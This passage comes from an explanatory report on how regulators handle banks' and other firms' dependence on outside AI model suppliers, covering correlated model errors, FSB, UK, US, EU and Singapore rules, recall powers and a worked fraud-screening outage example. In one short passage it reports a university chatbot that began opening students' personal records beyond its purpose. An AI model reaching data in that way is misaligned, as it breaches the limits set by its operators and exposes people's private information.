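| The same model, asked again (Chen) | 0.80 | 405 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 500 |

None of the measured correlations comes from fraud detection, so a bank would have to test both screens on its own past cases and count those that both missed. The second screen is still worth having in every row except the last. With a correlation of 0.25, it catches 356 of the 500 payments that the first one misses, though a bank that assumed independence would expect 475.

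Gorbett and colleagues also found that choosing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false statement. But their models were wrong far more than 5% of the time, so much of the overlap in their errors came from chance. When screens are accurate, most of the overlap comes from the correlation between their errors. In one of the tests, this correlation was about 0.1 lower for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family. A reduction of that size, from 0.36 to 0.26, would cut the joint misses in the example by about a quarter.

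As with backup pumps, a less accurate check can be the better choice if it is independent. In this example, an independent check that missed 29% of fraud would do as well as the second AI model. Fixed rules or a human reviewer might come closer to being independent than another language model. The bank would still have to measure how often they miss the same fraud as the first model, because a cleverly disguised payment may get past all of them.

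### Covering an outage

Shared errors matter much less when a bank needs a second model as a replacement than when it needs one as a check. A second model that misses exactly the same 5% of fraud as the first would be useless for checking it, but if a government order withdrew the first model, the second would still catch the other 95%.

The two purposes can conflict. A standby is easiest to use if it follows instructions and makes decisions much as the main model does, but a useful checker has to behave differently on the hard cases. A bank that uses one pair of models for both purposes can keep screening payments when either goes down, but it loses the check. With a correlation of 0.25, missed fraud would rise from 1.4% to 5% until the failed model returned.

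### Many organisations using the same model

Shared errors can also spread across organisations. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture, the overall result can be worse even if that algorithm is the best one available to each of them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, summarises this work and explains that the result is worse because the decision-makers' errors coincide. An employer that overlooks a good applicant does less harm if the next employer is likely to notice her.

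*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million real job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics. The algorithms, which were not language models, scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

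In an earlier study of 108 large US companies, by contrast, rejections fitted the pattern expected if companies decided independently. The comparison is limited, however, because that study used fictitious applications designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and some may be a poor match for all ten jobs.

Using different models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and used it to choose the top quarter of applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some agreement between the models is reasonable, because all 20 employers were filling the same job.

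Other researchers doubt that monoculture does so much harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Raghavan, who helped start the debate, has since questioned one of the main objections to monoculture, that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere (Hedden and Raghavan, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026).

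This debate is mostly about hiring, where applicants don't usually know what the algorithm gets wrong. Fraudsters, however, look for these errors. If ten banks use the same model to screen payments, a criminal who gets past it at one bank can try the same method at the other nine.

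## Rules now applied or proposed for dependence on AI suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to collect data on how far firms depend on the same AI suppliers. But few binding rules deal specifically with this dependence, and most of the rules that apply to it cover technology suppliers in general.

| Measure | Applies to | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
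| DORA | EU financial firms and designated suppliers | Binding | Same rules as for other technology suppliers |
| UK critical third parties regime | Designated suppliers | Binding | Can include AI suppliers |
| EU AI Act | AI developers and users | Binding, in stages | Duties on safety and information |
| US guidance on third parties (2023) | Banks | Guidance | Same advice as for other suppliers |
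| FSB sound practices (2026) | Financial firms worldwide | Voluntary | One of 12 practices concerns them |

### The FSB's indicators

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked its members how they tracked the use of AI in finance. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on AI use, usually by surveying financial firms. Only a few tried to judge how critical the AI services were, and they tended to rely on the firms' own assessments. The surveys generally left out the AI suppliers.

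That October the FSB proposed indicators to fill some of these gaps. The table gives a selection.

| What the regulator wants to know | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services, AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones, exposure to suppliers in a particular country, market share |
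| Substitutability | Cost and time to switch, price and performance of rival services, number of competitive suppliers |
| Importance of the users | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use third-party AI, and the share of the sector's assets held by all firms that use it this way |

Measuring exposure to a particular country would have been useful in June 2026. A bank that used models from two American companies had two suppliers, but the US government could restrict both.

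The criticality figures will be only as accurate as the firms' own judgements. If ten banks use the same model to screen payments but only four call it critical, a register of critical services will show only four dependent banks. Regulators could reduce this problem by defining certain uses, such as payment screening, as critical for all firms.

A register of contracts can also miss models that firms use without a contract. The FSB warned that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract but still create third-party risk. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A bank that keeps a copy of such a model on its own computers can go on using it after the developer withdraws it, but the bank then has to find and fix any faults itself or hire someone who can.

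### The FSB's practice on AI suppliers

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) released *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation on 10 June, two days before the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. It published the final version on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks to the final version, but the 12 practices remained voluntary.

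The twelfth practice asks financial firms to manage the risks of AI they get from others, including concentration and interruptions to the service. The June draft describes how a firm might do this:

1. Before choosing a supplier, the firm checks whether it meets the firm's needs and legal duties.
2. The firm negotiates a contract that covers audits, access to information, data security, continuity of service and termination.
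3. It asks for evidence about the model. This might be a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model's uses and known limits, or a certificate from an outside auditor.
4. If the evidence falls short, the firm adds compensating controls, which are extra precautions that make up for missing information. It might test the model more, start with low-risk work or have staff check more of the results. If no precautions are good enough, it may decide not to use the model.
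5. It records which AI suppliers it depends on, including those further down the supply chain. For its most important and riskiest uses, it prepares a way to carry on with another supplier or by hand.

The third step is weaker than it sounds because, as the FSB acknowledged, model cards are generally not written for financial firms. A card may cover how a developer built a model but not how a bank can safely connect it to its own systems. The FSB suggested that firms, regulators and suppliers develop versions for finance.

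Some of the compensating controls also do little to limit disruption if a model becomes unavailable. A warranty may entitle a bank to compensation, but the bank still needs another way to process payments in the meantime. Starting with low-risk work does help, because the bank loses less if the model stops working.

Working by hand is a realistic fallback only if the firm keeps enough trained staff. Suppose an insurer receives 1,600 claims a day and has 20 people who can each process 90 a day with AI or 30 without it. If the AI stops for ten working days, the staff complete 600 claims a day and build up a backlog of 10,000. Once the AI returns, they can process 1,800 a day, 200 more than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 50 working days. The insurer could recover faster by hiring temporary staff, but its competitors might be looking for the same people. According to DIGIT, the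 FSB's final report lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI. Such a loss would make 30 claims a day an optimistic estimate after a few years.

The draft's exit strategies cover "disruption or termination", which is broad enough to include a withdrawal ordered by a government. The draft also suggests that firms rehearse failures jointly with their AI suppliers and ask how the suppliers have tested their ability to cope with severe shortages of hardware or energy. A large bank can probably get answers, but a small insurer may not. The practices give the insurer no extra leverage because they are voluntary and address only financial firms.

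Mondaq (2026) reported that the FSB had not developed the practices to address recently identified risks from the newest and most powerful models, although it expected some of the practices to help.

### The dispute in the UK

The UK already had the power to supervise AI suppliers directly, through its regime for critical third parties, and the dispute was about how soon to use it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, accused the authorities of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. The regime had existed for more than a year, but the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers under it.

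The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers, and the FCA to publish practical guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI, both by the end of 2026. It also wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, which they were not doing at the time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

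The Treasury replied that financial firms already had to manage the risks of technology, including AI. It was gathering evidence on possible designations and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA rejected the criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

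In the most detailed reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier (Breeden, 2026). The evidence suggested that financial firms were not yet using more advanced AI in ways that would create a risk to the whole system. But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for such risks, thought they were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". The committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

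Breeden partly agreed with the MPs on stress tests. The Bank was studying how different paths of AI investment and adoption might affect financial stability, and was working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to see when AI agents that trade in markets might all act alike. These plans cover more than supplier failure, but an operational test could include one, such as the loss of the leading model for three weeks. This would show whether several banks expect to switch to the same replacement.

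The Bank and the FCA had also set up the AI Consortium in May 2025 to gather advice from industry and other experts. One of its four main topics is concentration, including reliance on outside model suppliers. Breeden said the consortium would publish a report in 2026. The consortium can recommend ways to manage AI risks, but only the authorities can turn its recommendations into rules.

A separate group of firms and authorities, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, has produced a "shared responsibility model", an agreed way for AI suppliers and financial firms to manage security risks. This could prevent some failures, because each side can otherwise assume that the other is dealing with a weakness, as ValuJet and SabreTech did over the safety caps. However, it covers security and not the risk that a supplier withdraws its AI model.

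The replies did not satisfy Meg Hillier, the committee's chair. She said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", according to Computer Weekly. After the Treasury designated four cloud companies in July, she welcomed the decision and said the committee would next look at how regulators put the regime into practice (Financial Institutions News (2026)).

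The designations so far meet only the cloud half of the committee's request. Overseeing Amazon, Google and Microsoft should give regulators some view of the AI that banks buy through these companies, but probably much less influence over a separate developer's decision to change or retire a model.

The Treasury has a reasonable case for waiting to designate a supplier. Designation requires time and money from the supplier and the regulators, and brings little benefit if banks use the supplier's model mainly to draft documents. But the first designations came 18 months after the regime took effect. Later ones should be quicker, since the authorities now have a procedure and some experience. If banks' use of AI grows as fast as the Financial Policy Committee thinks it could, the Treasury would still need to start gathering evidence well before the dependence becomes critical.

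### Guidance in the United States and Singapore

The United States has no equivalent of designation for AI suppliers. Its three main federal bank regulators rely on *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), which applies to suppliers of every kind. The guidance covers each stage of a relationship, from planning to termination, and advises banks to take more care over critical activities. Before ending a contract, a bank should consider whether it could move the work to another supplier, bring it in-house or stop doing it. The guidance does not have the force of law, although examiners can criticise a bank for unsafe practices.

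The same regulators' 2026 guidance on model risk (the harm that can come from relying on a wrong or misused model) excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that uses a language model to screen payments therefore has official advice on managing the supplier but not on checking that type of model. A good supplier contract doesn't fill this gap, because the service can run without interruption and still miss fraud.

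American regulators seem more inclined to relax the rules for simple uses of AI than to add new ones. In July 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for lighter oversight of low-risk AI, according to the journalist Kyle Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). Regulators could do this and still treat critical uses more strictly. But if several of a bank's low-risk tools share a model, supervisors who examine each tool separately could overlook how much the bank depends on that model.

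The federal government has been more specific about its own purchases. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write AI contracts that protect them from lock-in to one supplier. The contracts should let agencies move their data and models elsewhere, require the supplier to pass on the knowledge needed to run the system, and make prices clear. These terms bind a supplier only if it signs a contract containing them. They would help an agency that has months to replace a supplier, but an agency with only hours would need a replacement already running.

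Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed AI guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Stricter controls would apply to higher-rated uses, including those that depend on outside suppliers. The draft gave firms 12 months to adapt after MAS issued the final version. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risks.

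MAS had reviewed banks' practices the year before and found that some had updated their contingency plans for outside AI to cover failures, unexpected behaviour and the end of a supplier's support. These correspond closely to an outage, a faulty update and a retirement, and each needs a different plan. A bank can prepare for a retirement by testing a replacement, but it has to keep testing its current model to notice unexpected behaviour.

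### Continuity and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest binding law on AI. It deals mainly with harm that AI causes while it is working, and it doesn't generally require suppliers to keep a model available or to warn customers before withdrawing one.

Since August 2025, a developer that releases a new general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has had to give companies that build products on it information about the model's abilities and limits, and keep that information up to date. The information should help companies choose and test a model, but the rule gives them no right to keep using it.

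Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm arising from what a model can do or how widely people use it, whereas bank regulators use the term for a threat to the whole financial system. An outage might count as a serious incident if it badly disrupted critical infrastructure, but most outages would not.

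The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess whether a person should get a loan. The provider of such a system must make it robust, and may use backup plans to do so. If the system uses another company's model or components, the two companies need a written agreement on the information and technical help the provider will get. The Act doesn't require that agreement to include a notice period or continued access.

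The Act requires a warning only when the provider of a high-risk system finds that the system breaks the rules. The provider must then correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Customers can therefore also lose a model because of the Act, which does not guarantee them a substitute.

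Banks and insurers in the EU must rely on DORA for protection. Its definition of technology services covers AI services delivered over the internet, so a contract for one that supports a critical function must include a transition period. A foreign government's order could still cut that period short, because a contract cannot oblige a supplier to break the law. Hospitals and manufacturers fall outside DORA and depend more on the terms they can negotiate.

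### AI in aircraft and nuclear plants

Aviation and nuclear regulators have instead asked how a company could show that an AI component is safe enough to install. The European aviation regulator, EASA, proposed its first detailed standards for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Its 2024 guidance covers models that learn from data during development and do not change after approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use, which is much harder to approve because its behaviour can change after testing.

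The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has also begun with principles. In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear plants, which bases the amount of scrutiny on the consequences of a failure and on how much the AI does without human control. This is consistent with the NRC's rules on digital controls, which are stricter where a fault could disable an important safety function.

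All three agencies have focused much more on whether an AI component works safely than on whether an outside supplier might withdraw it. Their existing rules cover part of the problem. An aircraft maker remains responsible for an AI model it buys, just as Boeing was responsible for Spirit's fuselages. A nuclear operator must control the quality of its safety equipment no matter how many companies helped make it.

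Freezing a model also removes one kind of dependence, because the developer can't remotely switch off or replace the approved copy on board an aircraft. But the aircraft maker may still need the developer's help if a flaw appears years later, and every aircraft with the same copy will share that flaw. The approval rules don't cover every use of AI in these industries. An airline might use an online model to plan crew schedules, or a nuclear operator might use one to search its maintenance records. Losing access to these models could ground flights or delay repairs even if every certified system still worked.

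### Whether AI needs its own rules

Most financial authorities say they prefer technology-neutral rules, which set the same duties whether a firm uses AI, ordinary software or paper. The UK government told Parliament that it and the regulators believed the existing framework could regulate AI in finance effectively (Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services*). Industry largely agrees. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, supported a guidance-based approach led by existing authorities in its *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence on AI in financial services* (2025). Matthew Connell of the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, said good governance could deal with the risks without AI-specific regulation (CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*).

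Neutral rules have practical advantages, though companies that would have to follow new rules also have an obvious interest in calling them unnecessary. A bank needs an exit plan for an important service whether the service runs on a language model or a conventional database, so regulators could apply that duty to AI without a new law. Neutral rules are also more likely to still fit as technology changes. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 might have missed the AI agents that most of the larger survey's respondents had deployed by 2026. The American model-risk guidance shows the danger of defining a rule's scope by technology, because the guidance excludes the kinds of AI that are changing fastest.

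One of the two main reasons for specific rules on AI models is that a supplier can change a model's behaviour without interrupting the service, so rules on outages give customers little protection. The FSB describes banks that search suppliers' release notes for AI features they have not approved, and whose contracts require notice of changes. These precautions work only if the supplier announces the change and the bank is important enough to get the clause. EU legislators gave banks standard contractual rights in DORA because many could not negotiate them alone, and the same reasoning could support a right to notice of model changes.

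The other feature is that even the developer may not know why a model gave a particular answer. The FSB gives the example of an insurer whose supplier admitted that it did not fully understand how its language model arrived at its results. This makes the right to audit a supplier less useful. An inspector can check whether a data centre's backup generator starts, but the AI company may have no document that explains why its model rejected a claim. The insurer decided to ground the model in the insurer's own records, limit its use to some of the claims staff, and have qualified people check every result. It did this under general principles of risk management, which supports the neutral side, although a less careful insurer could have done much less under the same principles.

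The Treasury Committee and the regulators are closer than the argument in Parliament suggests. They disagree mostly about how much detail to require and how soon. The committee asked for guidance on how existing rules apply to AI and for the use of a power to designate suppliers of any kind. The regulators accept that they may need to do more. Breeden wrote that the Bank was keeping its technology-neutral approach under review and considering whether AI might need further "guardrails".

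A general duty to tell customers about significant changes may be difficult to write in detail, because someone has to decide which changes to a model are significant. Replacing a model with a new version clearly should count. But Fable 5 returned in July 2026 under the same name with a stricter filter, and a rule that covered only new versions would not have required Anthropic to tell customers about that change.

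## Which of the older rules would work for AI suppliers

Each of the older rules worked only under certain conditions. For example, airlines could recall the A320's faulty software quickly because an earlier version had already worked on the same aircraft. AI suppliers meet some of these conditions better than aircraft makers did, and others hardly at all.

| Tool | Condition that made it work | Does AI meet it? |
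|---|---|---|
| Dependency register | Users know what they have, and one authority combines their records | Partly in finance, rarely elsewhere |
| Direct oversight | The regulator has access, expertise and a penalty it can afford to use | Partly in finance, rarely elsewhere |
| User responsibility | The user can check the supplier's work and refuse it | Partly, because users can test the results |
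| Defect reporting | People recognise a defect and know who has the product | Suppliers know their direct customers, but defects are hard to define |
| Recall and rollback | A safe earlier version exists and is quick to install everywhere | Mostly, for models that the supplier hosts |
| Required diversity | The alternatives fail for different reasons | Better for outages than for errors |
| Standby capacity | The reserve is ready and has room for everyone | Doubtful, because spare computing power is limited |

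### Registers and direct oversight

A register of AI dependencies can go out of date quickly. A valve stays the same until someone replaces it, but a software company can switch its product to another model overnight, and the model's supplier can alter the model remotely. A useful entry therefore lists the model, its version, the cloud it runs on and the backup the product would switch to.

A bank's own staff may also leave gaps in its register. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that teams often build AI into their work without entering it in the firm's records of critical services. Shelby proposes that firms list every AI component in each important service and sort the components by what would happen without them. A component is substitutable if another model could take over in an acceptable time, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, such as manual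 processing, and irreducible if it has no workable fallback. The firm would then add up its uses of each supplier across all its services.

Only an authority that covers all the users can combine their registers. If 50 banks and 500 hospitals use the same model, bank regulators will see less than a tenth of the organisations that depend on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that any organisation that uses outside AI to process personal data runs similar risks, but that the mechanisms for managing them are much more limited outside finance, particularly across borders.

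Direct oversight has the same difficulty. The FAA and the NRC each oversee an industry built around one kind of machine, whereas a general-purpose model may serve banks, schools and armies at once. The supplier may also be much larger than its customers, and even a regulator that acts for every bank can demand too much of it. Suppose financial firms provide 5% of an AI company's revenue. If a new requirement would eliminate the profit on that business, the company could stop selling to banks, much as JPMorgan stopped settling government securities, and the banks would have fewer suppliers.

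Regulators also lack an agreed test that an AI model must pass. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that the science of assessing the most advanced models is unsettled and that outside testers can examine them only if the companies allow it. This is a serious problem for certifying models as safe, but less so for keeping services running. A regulator with legal access can check how long a supplier keeps old versions available, how much notice it gives and how fast it recovered in its last rehearsal, without first settling what makes a model safe.

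### Responsibility and defect reports

A bank can test a model's results, even though it can't inspect the model's decisions the way ValuJet's staff could have checked for a safety cap. Suppose the bank runs its fraud model each month on 1,000 newly confirmed cases of fraud, and the model normally misses about 50. If it misses 100 one month, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the number should typically vary by only about 7. With only 100 cases a month, misses would rise from the usual 5 to 10 or more by chance about once every three years.

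More misses might also mean fraudsters have changed their methods. The bank can check by rerunning an old set of cases. If the model now misses frauds it used to catch, the model itself has probably changed. A small bank may not see enough fraud for this test, but several small banks could pool their cases.

Testing doesn't help when the model is unavailable. The bank then needs a fallback, and Shelby warns that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control".

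Defect reporting is harder to apply to AI. A valve maker can check a faulty valve against its drawings, but a general-purpose model has no such specification for most of the tasks people give it. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor Anna August (2026) describes a university chatbot for general questions that had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but made no official record because no rule required one. The EU AI Act would not have required a report either. Its duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems starts in December 2027 and covers neither this kind of chatbot nor near misses.

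August proposes a fixed legal deadline for reporting incidents and independent audits that include systems still in testing. Auditors would gain business from this, but the university case shows how easily a near miss can go unrecorded.

Aviation offers one way to get fuller reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal that the EU separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability for them and set up independent investigators, as aviation does. A regulator could combine this approach with the personal fines in US nuclear rules. It could punish a company for staying silent and also bar others from using a promptly filed report as evidence against the company that filed it.

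AI suppliers could warn their customers more easily than Airbus, which did not know exactly which aircraft had its faulty software. They have an account for each direct customer and could warn all of them within minutes, though people who use the model through another company's product would depend on that company to pass the warning on. The number of reports may be a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September 2026, according to August. Regulators would need a reporting threshold based on the effect on customers, such as a specified drop in accuracy on a critical task.

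### Recall, diversity and reserves

A rollback should be easier for a hosted AI model than for an aircraft. The supplier can switch every customer to an earlier version from its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, whereas someone has to bring a data loader into the cockpit to change an aircraft's software. But the supplier must keep the earlier version ready to run, and it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that users have already downloaded.

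Some AI leaders want governments to have a formal recall power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes that the US government be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, as it can with aircraft. The power would apply to Anthropic itself and would cover four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Anthropic's accompanying legislative proposal adds fines linked to worldwide revenue.

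A standing procedure would probably be better than improvising. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that cyber fears twice forced officials to improvise regulation in the summer of 2026, over models from Anthropic and then OpenAI. But none of the measures Amodei lists deals with customers who lose a model they rely on. Aviation regulators do consider the effect on airlines. They let airlines fly the affected A320s to a repair base without passengers, and allowed time to inspect the Pratt & Whitney engines.

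An AI recall could similarly let banks and hospitals keep using the model for named tasks for 30 days. This would make sense if the government feared, as it did in June, that foreign spies might use the model, since a bank using it to screen for fraud would give spies little help. It would make much less sense if the model itself behaved dangerously.

Diversity works best when the alternatives have little in common. Two suppliers' models may make similar errors or fall under the same government order. A bank's old fixed rules for spotting fraud are less accurate than an AI model, but they don't depend on any AI company. They resemble the simple backups that the NRC accepts for digital controls in nuclear plants.

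A harder question is whether regulators should limit how many banks use the same AI model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a mathematical model of many AI agents built on one AI model. In it, adding more agents never removes the risk they share, and Nagaraj and Lee conclude that limits on shared dependence must be in place before a failure occurs. They also warn that using different AI models may not be enough, because agents that defer to one another under stress can still all act alike. Both are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, and the numbers in the paper are illustrative.

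Such a limit makes some customers use a worse model every day. Suppose ten banks use the best fraud model, which misses 5% of fraud, and a regulator makes five of them switch to the next best, which misses 7%. The average miss rate rises to 6%, so a fifth more fraud gets through. In return, the loss of either model stops five banks instead of ten. Under the formula for the harm from simultaneous failures, with *s* = 2 and the two models equally likely to fail, this halves the expected harm from withdrawals. Letting all ten banks use the best model but requiring them to have different backups would cost less than splitting them between two models, provided the backups work.

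Those backups need enough spare capacity for everyone who might use them. Suppose one supplier handles half of all AI work, and its rivals handle the other half using 80% of their computing power. If the first supplier stops, the rivals can take on only a quarter of its work. But general-purpose models do many kinds of work, and much of it can wait. If a tenth of the lost work is urgent, the rivals have more than enough capacity for it, as long as they handle payments and medical records before marketing copy. Somebody has to set that order in advance, and a bank regulator has no authority to decide whether a hospital or a bank goes first.

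Money can't replace a working backup. Banks hold capital against bad loans, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital, partly because some of the harm agents do is irreversible. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one customer but struggle to price a failure that affects every user of a model at once. It lists a regulator's withdrawal of a model as one possible cause of such a failure.

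### A fraud model withdrawn at 5 p.m.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent and worth £1,000 each on average. It screens payments with one supplier's model. At 5 p.m. on a Friday, the supplier withdraws the model from all customers because of a government order, and access returns 18 days later. The bank's staff can check 2,000 flagged payments a day. All these figures are assumptions.

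| Screening method | Fraud missed per day | Genuine payments flagged per day | Total flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn model | 25 | 1,000 | 1,475 |
| Second supplier's model | 50 | 1,400 | 1,850 |
| Old fixed rules | 150 | 5,000 | 5,350 |
| No screening | 500 | 0 | 0 |

That evening, an older model from the same supplier may be the quickest replacement, if the order does not cover it and the bank has tested it. Otherwise the bank can switch to a second supplier's model within minutes if it already has a contract, a working connection and recent test results. If it has none of these, it needs the rules it used before the AI model, which it may have scrapped. Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaced a rules engine with an AI model for monitoring transactions, and puts the model in the highest-risk group if the firm no longer has the old engine or anything similar. A bank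 in that position must either let payments through unscreened, with £500,000 of fraud a day, or stop them and delay people's wages.

The manager on duty can see from the register what else has stopped. The customer-service assistant may use the same model, for example, and fail just as customers start calling about blocked payments. If the Treasury has designated the supplier, UK rules require it to send its clients and the regulators an initial report. The report may not include a time for the model's return, because the supplier may not know. The bank is still responsible to its customers, whoever caused the problem. Defect reporting helps little here, because the model was working properly.

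A bank that uses its old rules has a staffing problem in the first week as well as an accuracy problem. The rules flag 5,350 payments a day and staff can check only 2,000, so after five days about 16,750 are waiting, most of them genuine. If the bank released the payments it had no time to check, and staff picked the 2,000 at random, they would find only about 131 of the 500 frauds each day. The bank would then miss about 369 frauds a day instead of 150. Checking the largest payments first would reduce the total amount lost, though many customers would still lose smaller sums.

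Meanwhile, the bank tests the second supplier's model. Suppose the model is ready after five days, which is fast. If the bank has held every flagged payment until someone could check it, it misses 125 more frauds a day than usual for five days and then 25 more a day for 13 days. That is 950 extra missed frauds, or £950,000. Regulators may find that several banks are moving to the same second supplier and ask it to serve payment screening first. They are more likely to succeed if they already oversee that supplier.

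With a second model tested in advance, the bank would have lost £450,000 more than usual instead of £950,000. That saves £500,000 per withdrawal, but only £50,000 a year on average if withdrawals happen once in ten years. A second contract, regular testing and staff time could easily cost more than that, so a bank that counts only its own fraud losses might reasonably decide against them. A regulator would also count delayed wages and the effect of several banks struggling at once.

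Keeping the old fraud-screening rules may be better value. Compared with no screening, they prevent 350 frauds a day, which avoids £1.75 million in losses over the five days it takes to prepare the second model. The bank still has to update the rules as fraud changes and have people ready to check what the rules flag, but it does not need another AI supplier.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to choose a second model beforehand. For each task, the firm names the best-scoring model from a different supplier and records how far its score falls below the main model's. This gives the firm an early idea of how much quality it would lose by switching, but a bank needs to test the second model on its own cases to learn how much more fraud it would miss.

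### Arguments over the three industries as models

Most published proposals to copy these industries deal with dangerous AI models more than with dependence on suppliers. Amodei wants an agency like the FAA. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that oversees US securities brokers under SEC supervision. Google DeepMind, which Hassabis heads, would have to submit its models to the new body. *The AI Regulatory Commission*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), cites the NRC as a precedent for a new federal agency. Sunstein would prefer the agency to be independent of the president but doubts that the courts would allow this.

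Supporters of these comparisons usually want to borrow general principles. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that aviation's technical standards may not suit AI, but recommends the industry's approach to documentation, responsibility and independent checks. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues more narrowly that aviation's requirements can apply to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, but not to the system itself. For example, a bank could write a specification stating what its fraud model may block, the conditions under which the specification is valid, and the evidence that supports it.

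*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern weapons, but scholars writing about domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic that AI rules could build on older ones. This is weak evidence that the rules would work, because Hatz included only works written to draw such lessons. Hatz makes a better point in arguing that an imperfect comparison can still be useful, since we also learn from finding out why a nuclear rule would fail for AI.

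AI lacks the precise standards of the older industries, as critics point out, but the contrast is smaller than *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) suggests. The paper compares current AI rules with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and with the record of DO-178, the main standard for airborne software. It reports no commercial crash caused by a failure of software certified under DO-178. However, regulators do not apply the one-in-a-billion limit to software itself, and the crash record leaves out cases where software correctly follows a bad design, as the flight-control software did in the two 737 MAX crashes.

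Nuclear regulation is also demanding. It often relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) found only limited work on safety cases for AI in such industries, and the examples it cites involve hypothetical systems.

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) argues that tests before release cannot show whether an AI model is safe, because people may give it any task and connect it to tools that did not exist when the regulator tested it. Stoica would accept such tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent checks of what AI does in use. Stoica has co-founded several technology companies and so has a commercial interest in the rules.

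This argument is strong against certifying a model for every use, but weaker against testing it for a single job. A fraud screen receives payments and flags some of them, so a bank can test it on realistic cases before relying on it and keep testing it afterwards. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) similarly favors applying existing laws to AI within each industry. But then nobody would be responsible for adding up the dependence across industries.

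### Whether new rules would entrench large suppliers

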